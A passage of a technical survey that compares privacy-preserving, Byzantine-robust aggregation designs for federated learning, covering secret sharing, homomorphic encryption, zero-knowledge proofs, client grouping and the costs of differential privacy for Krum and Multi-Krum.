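Two servers can hide both the distances and the selection if they use a simpler rule. *FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) uses the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings of bits differ. The servers add up each client's Hamming distances to all other clients and reject the client if this total is more than two standard deviations from the mean. The whole computation runs on shares, so the servers never learn which updates they accepted, or how many.

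Chandran and colleagues also remove the extra upload that two servers normally require. One of the two shares of an update is random, so the client sends one server a 128-bit seed from which the server generates that share. Only the other server receives a full-length vector. The two servers must follow the protocol and not collude with each other, but either may collude with clients.

The drawback is a weaker filter than Krum, which tolerates up to 48 malicious clients out of 100. At most a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two standard deviations or more above the mean. If 20 of 100 clients send identical malicious updates, their equal totals raise the standard deviation so much that none of them exceeds the limit, however different they are from the honest clients.

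### Why ranking is hard on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. The server adds or multiplies ciphertexts, and whoever holds the secret key decrypts the correct answer. Partially homomorphic schemes allow only one of the two operations. Paillier encryption, for example, allows addition, which is enough for a plain average. Fully homomorphic schemes allow both, so the server can also compute squared distances.

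Ranking the distances is the hard part, as it is with secret-shared values. Suppose arithmetic wraps round at 101, with 1 to 50 counting as positive and 51 to 100 as negative. A polynomial that returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 for all others has degree 100. Each level of multiplication can at most double the degree, so the server needs seven levels, compared with one for a squared distance. With a 32-bit prime, the same comparison needs 32 levels.

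Each level also adds noise to the ciphertext, and too much noise makes it impossible to decrypt. Methods that split numbers into digits reduce the number of levels, but Multi-Krum still needs many comparisons. With 100 clients, comparing every pair of each client's 99 distances takes about 485,000 comparisons, and ranking the scores takes more.

In *SABLE*, Choffrut, Sirdey and colleagues (2023) examined the main robust rules and chose the trimmed mean over Krum. The trimmed mean treats every coordinate the same way, so the server can pack many coordinates into one ciphertext and sort them all at once. The server learns nothing about the updates, but it must follow the protocol. The clients decrypt the result, and if each holds the whole key, any one of them could help the server read every update. The system is designed for at most 15 clients. Processing a random subset of them made it up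 to nine times faster.

*Lancelot* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps Multi-Krum by moving the ranking out of the encrypted computation. The server computes encrypted distances and sends them to a trusted key centre. The centre decrypts and sorts them, then returns an encrypted list of ones and zeros that marks the selected clients. The server multiplies this list by the encrypted updates and adds up the results, and the centre decrypts the sum.

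The centre learns every distance and which updates are selected, although the paper claims "zero information leakage". The centre and the server could decrypt every update if they colluded, so the trust assumption is similar to that of the two-server protocol. Mai, Yan and Pang note in *RFLPA* that the earlier encrypted systems PEFL, PBFL and ShieldFL also depend on two parties that do not collude.

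The computation is slow even without encrypted ranking. Jiang and colleagues timed three versions of Multi-Krum with 50 clients: one without encryption, one with the standard OpenFHE library, and one with their own software on graphics processors.

| Model | No encryption | OpenFHE | Lancelot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 62,000 parameters | 10 s | 1,515 s | 63 s |
| ResNet-34, 21.3 million parameters | 41 s | 334,631 s | 14,185 s |

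For the larger model, Lancelot reduces the time per epoch from almost four days to just under four hours, which is still about 350 times as long as without encryption. At that rate, 200 epochs would take over a month.

*SRFed* (2026) avoids most of this overhead with functional encryption, in which a special key lets its holder learn one chosen function of the encrypted data. The server uses such keys to run its attack detection mainly on plaintext values, and it decrypts and aggregates the accepted updates in a single step. ShieldFL needs several rounds of interaction for the same task. According to the formulas in the efficiency analysis, *SRFed* needs less computation and communication than ShieldFL. *SRFed* gains speed by letting the server read some results of the detection step, so its privacy depends on how much those results reveal.

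### Letting clients prove their own weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A client could use one to prove that it followed a rule, and the server would only have to check the proof.

A client cannot compute its own Krum score, so *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses FLTrust, which compares each update with a public reference. The paper states that its software also supports Krum, but describes no protocol for it.

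ByzSFL has two servers. The key server owns a small trusted dataset, from which it computes a reference update g* for each round. Each client i then computes a trust score from the angle between its own update gᵢ and the reference:

TSᵢ = max(0, ⟨g*, gᵢ⟩ / (‖g*‖ · ‖gᵢ‖))

The client scales its update to the same length as the reference, multiplies it by the score and encrypts the result. It also encrypts the score and proves that it has done all this correctly. The second server checks the proofs and adds up the valid ciphertexts. The key server decrypts only the two totals and divides the total of the weighted updates by the total of the scores to get a weighted average.

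An update that points away from the reference gets a score of zero. An attacker can push sideways by at most half the length of the reference, by sending an update at 45° to it. If all honest updates equal the reference, ten such attackers among 100 clients move the average sideways by about 5% of the reference's length, and 90 attackers move it by about 61%. Even 90 attackers cannot reverse the average's direction relative to the reference. Multi-Krum has no guarantee with so many attackers.

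The method depends on the trusted dataset. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the dataset is given less weight even if most other hospitals resemble it, whereas Multi-Krum would favor updates close to the majority. The two servers must not collude, or they could decrypt individual updates. The key server also sets up the proof system, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs.

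Fan and colleagues measured 38 seconds per round for a model with 19,000 parameters, compared with 3,224 seconds for a version that computed the scores under fully homomorphic encryption. Each proof is only 803 bytes, but each encrypted parameter takes about 420 bytes, so a client uploads 128 megabytes for a model with 304,000 parameters.

The proving time of 8.4 seconds for 304,000 parameters looks too short, because the proof is supposed to cover the encryption of every entry, and a single Paillier encryption involves thousands of multiplications of very large numbers. The measured proof may have covered less. If it left out the encryption, a client could prove a score for one update and send another.

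### What a bound on each update can do

In RoFL (2021), EIFFeL (2022) and ACORN (2023), each client proves a simpler claim, that its hidden update stays within a fixed limit, for example on its length or its largest entry. The server then learns the sum of the valid updates, as in ordinary secure aggregation. These systems need only one server and replace Multi-Krum with a plain average of bounded updates.

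A bound stops attackers from sending enormous updates. If every update may be at most as long as an honest one, replacing one of 100 honest clients with an attacker can shift the average by at most 2% of that length. A bound on each entry would also stop the wrap-round attack on BREA.

However, a limit on an update's size doesn't restrict its direction. Suppose the five honest clients again send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the limit is 1.2. Two attackers can both send −1.2, which reduces the average from 1.0 to 0.37. Multi-Krum with f = 2 and m = 3 rejects both and returns 1.0. When honest clients agree closely, attackers can shift Multi-Krum's result only slightly, but a fixed limit doesn't tighten as honest clients agree more.

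The bound does better than Multi-Krum if the attackers stay close to the honest updates. If both attackers send 1.2, the average of all seven updates is 1.06, while Multi-Krum selects three copies of 1.2 and returns 1.2. A bound also keeps honest clients with unusual data, as long as their updates are not too long. It is weaker than Multi-Krum against attackers who stand out from the other clients.

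Proofs for every entry take a long time. Fan and colleagues measured 122 to 131 seconds per round for RoFL with 19,000 parameters. In tests by Kasyap and colleagues, RoFL took 278 seconds with 62,000 parameters and 4,742 seconds with 818,000. EIFFeL shares the checking among the clients, but its communication grows with the square of the number of clients.

The zPROBE system saves time by checking only a random sample of entries. This is a poor defence against an attacker who changes one parameter by a large amount. If the system checks 1,000 entries out of a million, it has a 0.1% chance of finding the change.

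### Comparing groups instead of clients

With grouping, the server divides the clients into groups, each group runs ordinary secure aggregation, and the server applies Krum or Multi-Krum to the group averages. This needs no extra server or proofs. The server sees each group's average but no individual update. If a malicious client leaves out a mask, it spoils only its own group's sum, and Multi-Krum will probably reject the result as an outlier.

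Grouping is bucketing with the averages computed securely, and it has the same drawback: one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. With 100 clients in groups of five, Krum receives 20 inputs. Blanchard and colleagues' condition, 2f + 2 < n, then allows at most eight bad groups. Krum therefore tolerates at most eight attackers if each is in a different group, compared with 48 without grouping.

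Larger groups tolerate fewer attackers but hide each client better. The last column of the next table gives the chance that everyone else in an honest client's group colludes with the server, which would let the server work out that client's update. It assumes that 10 of the 100 clients collude and that the grouping is random.

| Group size | Inputs to Krum | Attackers tolerated in separate groups | Chance that an honest client is exposed in a round |
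|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 48 | certain |
| 2 | 50 | 23 | 1 in 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 1 in 170 billion |

Attackers who share a group do less damage, but this helps only a little. With groups of five, nine attackers spoil more than eight groups in 17% of random groupings, and ten do so in 45%. A server that draws new groups every round would soon draw such a grouping. It would also give colluders more chances to expose a client. Over 3,000 rounds, the risk that a client in a group of five is exposed at least once rises to about 15%.

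Grouping also discards more updates from honest clients. If Multi-Krum keeps 12 of the 20 groups, it drops 40 clients in every round, and at least 32 of them are honest when there are eight attackers. Without grouping, the server could set f = 8 and drop only eight clients.

The server must not control the grouping, or it could place a target among its own colluders. *ClusterGuard* (Zhao, Wan and Guan) prevents this with verifiable random functions. Each client uses its secret key to compute a random-looking number and a proof that it computed the number correctly, and these numbers determine the groups.

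Zhao and colleagues' server filters the group sums by direction and length instead of using Krum. They assume fewer attackers than groups, which guarantees at least one clean group. With 20 groups, this allows up to 19 attackers. Near that limit, the filter cannot rely on most groups being honest, because 20 attackers placed at random would leave only about six clean groups on average. They report that accuracy stayed close to normal with 20% of clients malicious, and that the system was more than twice as fast as established secure aggregation protocols.

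### Trust, leakage and cost compared

The performance figures in the table come from different computers, models and numbers of clients, so they do not show which design is fastest. The limits on the number of attackers are for 100 clients and assume the server sets f correctly for rules that need it.

| Design and rule | Who must be honest | What it reveals beyond the result | Attackers tolerated | Reported cost |
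|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, two servers: Multi-Krum | Both servers follow the protocol and do not collude | Distances and selection, to one server | 48 | Client upload at most about doubled |
| Kasyap and colleagues: Krum | At least one server, by design | Scaled differences in every coordinate, to the servers; small entries, to anyone who reads the commitments | 48 | Over 100 s on the servers with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters |
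| Chandran and colleagues: Hamming filter | Both servers follow the protocol and do not collude | Nothing, by design | Fewer than 20 if they send identical updates | Client upload about the same as without protection |
| Jiang and colleagues: Multi-Krum | Key centre is trusted and does not collude with the server | Distances and selection, to the key centre | 48 | 14,185 s per epoch with 50 clients and 21.3 million parameters |
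| Choffrut and colleagues: trimmed mean | Server follows the protocol and does not collude with clients who hold the key | Nothing to the server | 49 in theory, but designed for at most 15 clients | Up to nine times faster with a random subset of clients |
| Fan and colleagues: FLTrust | Servers do not collude; key server is honest and has representative data | Total of the trust scores, to the key server | No fixed limit | 38 s per round with 19,000 parameters |
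| RoFL: bounded average | Server follows the protocol | Whether each update is within the limit | No fixed limit, but every attacker adds to the error | 122 to 131 s per round with 19,000 parameters |
| Groups of five: Krum on group averages | Server does not control the grouping or collude with the rest of a client's group | Average of every group, to the server | 8 in separate groups | Depends on the secure aggregation protocol |

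## What the combined protocols still reveal, and the price of added noise

Protocols that run Multi-Krum on hidden updates, such as BREA and the two-server design, still reveal the distances between updates, the selected clients, or both to at least one party. Even a protocol that hid these would publish the average of the selected updates. Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals about any one client, but the noise it adds makes the model less accurate and can make malicious updates harder to tell apart from honest ones.

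### What the distances show

From the distances, the server can work out the shape that the updates form, but not the shape's position or orientation. For any three updates A, B and C,

⟨B − A, C − A⟩ = ½ · (‖B − A‖² + ‖C − A‖² − ‖B − C‖²)

so the distances give every angle as well as every length. Any other set of updates with the same distances is the original set rotated, reflected or shifted as a whole.

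The average of the selected updates fixes the position of the whole set. Suppose three clients send 2, 5 and 9, and the server selects the first two and learns their average, 3.5. The only other values that fit both the distances and the average are 5, 2 and −2. With a million entries per update, the set can be rotated around the average in infinitely many ways without changing the distances or the average, so the server usually cannot determine any entry.

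The server can still tell which clients have similar data from the distances between their updates. If a million entries in each update vary independently, sampling noise changes the squared distance between two honest updates by only about 0.14%, so even a small difference in the clients' data is detectable. A server that coordinates hospitals could see which ones have similar patients, though not what those patients have in common.

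### How colluders turn distances into measurements

Distances reveal more if the server also knows some of the updates, either because clients share theirs with it or because it runs some clients itself. Suppose two colluding clients sent (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the squared distances from these updates to the target's update (x, y) are 25 and 17. Then x² + y² = 25 and (x − 4)² + y² = 17. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 8x − 16 = 8, so the server learns that x is 3 and y is either 4 or −4.

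The updates of k colluders span a flat space of up to k − 1 dimensions. For example, two points span a line and three span a plane. The server can use the distances to compute the target's projection onto this space. The average of the selected updates can add one more dimension, because the server knows that average and can compute the target's distance from it. With ten colluders and a million parameters, the server learns the target update's components in ten directions out of a million. If the update points in a random direction, these ten components capture about 1/100,000 of its squared length.

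But colluders can choose the directions. Suppose two of them send rounded updates that agree in every entry except one, where the first has 300 and the second has 301. If the target has v in that entry, its squared distance from the first colluder exceeds its squared distance from the second by

(v − 300)² − (v − 301)² = 2(v − 300) − 1

The other entries cancel. If the server finds a difference of 13, then v is 307. Both updates can otherwise look ordinary. Multi-Krum doesn't have to select them, because the server sees every distance.

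The same method works for any direction. For example, if the two updates differ by a small multiple of the gradient that one patient's record would produce, the distances show how far the target's update extends along that gradient, which may suggest whether the hospital trained on that patient.

Egger and Bitar, like So and colleagues, assume that the server does not collude with clients, so their guarantees do not cover this attack. ByzSecAgg's added noise does not prevent the attack, because the distances stay exact.

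### What the selection shows

With m = n − f, Multi-Krum rejects f clients in every round, so a single rejection reveals little. If 100 clients had similar data and f were 10, each would be rejected in about 10 of every 100 rounds. A hospital rejected in 90 almost certainly has unusual data, unless it is an attacker. In BREA, the other clients can also see these rejections, because the server announces the selection. Clients also learn the final selection in the basic version of Egger and Bitar's protocol, although an extra round of private retrieval would hide it from them.

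The number of selected updates determines how well their average hides each one. With m = 1, the output is a single client's update, and the server can try to reconstruct that client's data as if there were no secure aggregation. Egger and Bitar point out that BREA and ByzSecAgg use Multi-Krum to avoid this. Their own protocol can use Krum safely because nearest-neighbour mixing has already turned each candidate into a sum of n − f updates.

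Colluders whose updates are selected can subtract them from the sum. In BREA's main experiment, m was 13 and there were 12 attackers. If the server selected all 12, they could work out the one honest update in the sum. With m = n − f = 28, the sum would contain at least 16 honest updates.

### Subtracting one round from another

Suppose Multi-Krum selects clients 1 to 90 in one round, and in the next round client 91 replaces client 90. The server can subtract the first sum from the second. If the other 89 updates have not changed, the result is client 91's update minus client 90's, but they usually have changed, because clients train on new samples. If each update has noise with standard deviation σ in every entry, the 89 changes add an error of about 13σ per entry, which hides most differences between two clients.

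Published attacks on ordinary secure aggregation combine many rounds instead of two. Each round gives the server one equation, which sets the known sum equal to the total of the participants' unknown updates. With enough different groups of participants, the server can solve for the individual updates. It must know or infer who took part in each round. Each client's updates must also stay similar from round to round, and a malicious server can make this more likely by sending out the same model repeatedly.

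Client momentum protects Multi-Krum against attackers who hide in the noise, but it also makes subtraction easier. With β = 0.99, only 1% of each vector is new each round. If the true gradients barely change, the error from the 89 other clients falls from 13σ to about 0.09σ per entry.

One defence is to put clients into fixed batches that always take part together. The server can then get only sums over whole batches, no matter how it combines the rounds. Multi-Krum breaks this defence because it selects clients individually and can split a batch. Applying Multi-Krum to batch averages would preserve the defence, but each attacker could then spoil a whole batch.

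### Differential privacy and sensitivity

A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set A of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ

With ε = 0.5, changing D to D′ makes any set of outputs at most about 1.65 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Neighbouring datasets differ in one record under item-level privacy and in all of one client's data under user-level privacy. User-level privacy therefore protects a hospital as a whole as well as each of its patients.

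The usual method is to add Gaussian noise to the result. The amount depends on the sensitivity Δ, which is the greatest distance the result can move when one dataset replaces a neighbouring one. For ε below 1, a standard deviation of

Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

in every entry is enough for one round. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 10.6 · Δ. Further rounds reveal more, so for a fixed total ε the noise in each round must grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

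Noise protects only the results it is added to. If BREA added noise only to the final average, the server would still see the exact distances, which change whenever a client's data change. The protocol would therefore not be differentially private towards the server. Jinhyun So and colleagues leave combining BREA with differential privacy to future work.

### How far one client can move Multi-Krum

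Suppose the server first shortens every update longer than C to length C. Replacing one client's update then moves the plain average by at most 2C/n, but it can move Krum's output by as much as 2C. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with five clients and f = 1. Three clients send a vector of length C and two send its opposite, so Krum returns the vector of the larger group. If one of the three sends the opposite vector instead, Krum returns that vector, and the output moves by 2C.

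Xiang and colleagues give no figure for Multi-Krum, but one follows from counting. With m = n − f, the selections before and after the change each leave out f clients, so at most f members of the old selection are missing from the new one. Exchanging f updates for f others changes the sum by at most 2Cf. The client whose update changed may be in both selections, which adds at most 2C. Dividing by the n − f selected updates gives

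Δ ≤ 2C(f + 1)/(n − f)

For n = 100 and f = 10, this limit is 0.24C, and the output can move that far. Suppose 79 clients send 0, ten send a vector of length C and ten send its opposite. The last client joins one of the groups of ten, and Multi-Krum rejects the other. The output has length 11C/90 and points towards the larger group. If the last client switches groups, the output moves by 22C/90, or 0.24C.

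| Rule | Sensitivity | n = 100, f = 10 | n = 6,500, f = 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2C/n | 0.020C | 0.00031C |
| Trimmed mean | 2C/(n − 2f) | 0.025C | 0.00038C |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 2C(f + 1)/(n − f) | 0.24C | 0.22C |
| Krum | 2C | 2C | 2C |

If attackers make up a fixed share of the clients, Multi-Krum's sensitivity hardly falls as more clients join. With 6,500 phones, a million parameters, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise added in one round has a norm of about 3.3C for the plain average and about 2,400C for Multi-Krum. A small m increases the sensitivity. When m is at most n/2, the two selections may have no members in common, and the general bound on sensitivity is 2C, as for Krum.

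If the server adds this noise itself, it sees the result without noise, so the clients have to trust it. In a protocol based on secret sharing, clients could instead secret-share their own noise vectors and add the shares to the selected sum. The noise would not affect the distances, but the protocol would have to stop attackers from submitting noise vectors with very large norms.

### When clients add noise to their updates

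Clients that trust nobody can add noise before they send anything. Suppose each client limits the gradient of every record to length C and averages the gradients over a batch of 100 records. One record can change this average by at most 0.02C. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, item-level privacy for one round requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.21C in every entry. In a model with a million parameters, the noise vector is about 212C long, compared with at most C for the averaged gradient.

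This noise makes malicious updates much harder to detect, and the error bound that Bareilles and colleagues proved for Multi-Krum grows with it. Attackers can also change a single parameter by more. Ten attackers among 100 clients can each add 212C to one entry of their update without standing out, which shifts the average by about 24C. Rejecting long updates does not help, because the honest ones are just as long.

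The honest clients' noise that remains in the average has a length of about 22C, so in one round it does as much damage as the attack. Over many rounds, though, the noise largely cancels out and the attack does not. In general, the squared length of the attackers' shift is about f²/(n − f) times that of the remaining noise. This ratio is 1.1 for 10 attackers among 100 clients and 72 for 650 among 6,500.

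### Batch sizes that grow with the model

In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) calculated how client noise affects the earlier guarantees for Krum and similar rules. Krum's guarantee requires an honest update's typical error to be at most 1/η of the gradient's length, and privacy noise adds to that error. This noise grows with √d, where d is the number of model parameters, and shrinks with the batch size b, so larger models need larger batches.

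For Krum, they found that b must grow at least in proportion to √(nd). With the values above, n = 100 and f = 10, each client would need a batch of about 440,000 records, even if sampling added no noise and the gradient had its full length C. If √κ* replaces η, the published limit for Multi-Krum with m = 90 reduces the batch to about 34,000. The minimum batch size then loses the factor √n but still grows with √d.

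They also studied minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which averages the set of n − f updates with the smallest maximum distance between any two. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, they estimated that the batch must contain more than 5,000 records unless almost every client is honest.

In their experiments, 11 clients trained a model with only 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites. The server used MDA. Five of the clients were malicious and used either the attack of Baruch and colleagues or that of Xie and colleagues.

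- With batches of 10, training worked without noise or attackers, but noise alone seriously disrupted it.
- With batches of 50, it withstood either noise or an attack, but the two together clearly reduced MDA's protection.
- With batches of 500, it withstood both together.

Guerraoui and colleagues therefore describe a conflict that is hard to resolve in practice but not strictly impossible to resolve. Their condition on the noise is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, so training may succeed even when it isn't met.

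They also proved that, for strongly convex problems (which have a single minimum), the training error can grow in proportion to d even under a rule that meets the 2017 definition of resilience. Their worst case is a hypothetical rule that returns one honest client's noisy gradient each round. A rule that averages many clients can do better, so this growth in error is not a lower limit for every rule.

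### A limit for every algorithm

A limit that no algorithm can avoid came two years later from Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. They assume that each client holds r records and that everything it sends must be differentially private for each record, because the server is curious. The training error, meaning the excess loss on the honest clients' data, is then at least of the order of

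d/(ε²nr²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²r²) + (f/n) · G²

if constants and logarithms are left out. The first term is the cost of privacy alone. The third is the cost of robustness when honest clients have different data, where G² again measures that difference. The middle term arises only when an algorithm must provide both.

The proof of the middle term uses one real client, f clients whose records are all −1, and n − f − 1 clients whose records are all +1. Any group of n − f clients could be the honest one, so the algorithm's answer has to be accurate for every such group. An accurate answer would therefore reveal the real client's average fairly precisely. Differential privacy limits that precision, so the algorithm's error cannot be too small.

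The proof of the first term requires a very small ε, below about 0.007 for 100 clients with 1,000 records each. Allouah and colleagues say a different argument removes this condition but gives a slightly weaker bound. The middle term holds for any ε below 1, given a suitable δ.

The middle term is f/d times the first. With ten attackers and a million parameters, the extra cost of combining privacy and robustness is therefore only 1/100,000 of the cost of privacy alone, provided that the aggregation rule is good enough. Allouah and colleagues match the bound up to a logarithmic factor, for smooth and strongly convex problems, with the following algorithm:

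1. Each client clips the gradient of every record, averages them and adds Gaussian noise.
2. It updates its momentum with the noisy gradient and sends the momentum to the server.
3. The server considers every group of n − f clients and measures how much their vectors vary in the direction of greatest variation.
4. It averages the group for which this variation is smallest.

The smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) rule is far too slow for most uses. With 100 clients and f = 10, it has to examine about 17 trillion groups.

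Privacy noise spreads evenly over all d directions, so its total variance is d times its variance in any one direction. SMEA works well because its error limit depends only on the largest variance in one direction, whereas Multi-Krum's depends on the total, which can multiply the middle term by d. With ten attackers, the guaranteed limit on the extra error then rises from 1/100,000 of the error due to privacy to about ten times that error. The attack on one entry, whose squared effect was 1.1 times that of the remaining noise, suggests that much of this loss is real and not just the result of a weak proof.

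The 2021 analysis suggested that the conflict between privacy and resilience worsens as models grow, whatever the aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues object that this analysis relied on the 2017 definition of resilience, which they consider restrictive. Under their own definition, combining privacy with resilience adds little further error for large models, though the error from privacy alone still grows with model size.

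### Sharing randomness or trusting the server

Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that privacy and robustness help each other if clients trust the server with their updates. An estimate that hardly moves when one person's data change is easier to make private and harder for one attacker to manipulate.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, developed CAFCOR for cases where clients do not trust the server. Each pair of clients shares a secret random seed, as in secure aggregation, and uses it to add noise that is correlated between them. They prove that CAFCOR's accuracy is close to what a trusted server could achieve, even if malicious clients collude with the server. The correlated noise cancels fully only when both clients' updates have equal weight, so a rule that rejects one update leaves part of the noise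 behind.

Xiang and colleagues assume a trusted server and user-level privacy. They prove that for some datasets, the average squared length of the final gradient is at least of the order of

(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · dG² · ln(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²)

Like the 2023 bound, this bound applies to every algorithm. It does not depend on the number of records per client, because in the worst case all of a client's records are identical. Robustness multiplies the privacy term by 1 + f/n, which is always below 1.5. Since the bound ignores constant factors, it does not show that combining robustness and privacy adds substantial error when the server is trusted.

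Their algorithm, ByzULDP, uses the trimmed mean. The server first blends each client's momentum with the previous round's noisy result, with weight β on the old result. This multiplies the sensitivity by 1 − β. The trimmed mean shifts and scales along with its inputs, so this is equivalent to adding ordinary noise to the result and then taking a running average over the rounds. When attackers are a fixed share of the clients, the error for strongly convex problems matches the lower bound in its dependence on d, n and ε, but a gap remains for other problems.

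The privacy definition assumes that attackers know only what the server has published in earlier rounds. These attackers are weaker than those in the usual Byzantine model, but an attacker who could see every honest update would not need to infer anything from the noisy result.

The experiments used 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, to train image classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 800 rounds. Each client had images from only two of the ten classes. With user-level privacy, the trimmed mean was the most accurate rule under attack. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the result from a reference point, was the only other rule to reach useful accuracy within ByzULDP. The geometric median and the coordinate-wise median failed. CAFCOR, which does not require a trusted server, was less accurate than the trimmed mean.

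Xiang and colleagues did not test Krum or Multi-Krum. In their setting, the trimmed mean has a sensitivity of 0.004C, while Multi-Krum with m = 750 has a sensitivity of at most 0.67C and would need about 167 times as much noise at that limit. The geometric median, which failed, has a sensitivity of 2C, only three times Multi-Krum's limit. Multi-Krum would therefore probably fail as well if the server calibrated the noise to this worst case. The trimmed mean gives the same kind of privacy with far less noise, so the privacy guarantee itself does not require this much. Multi-Krum needs more because a change in one update can replace up to f others in the average.
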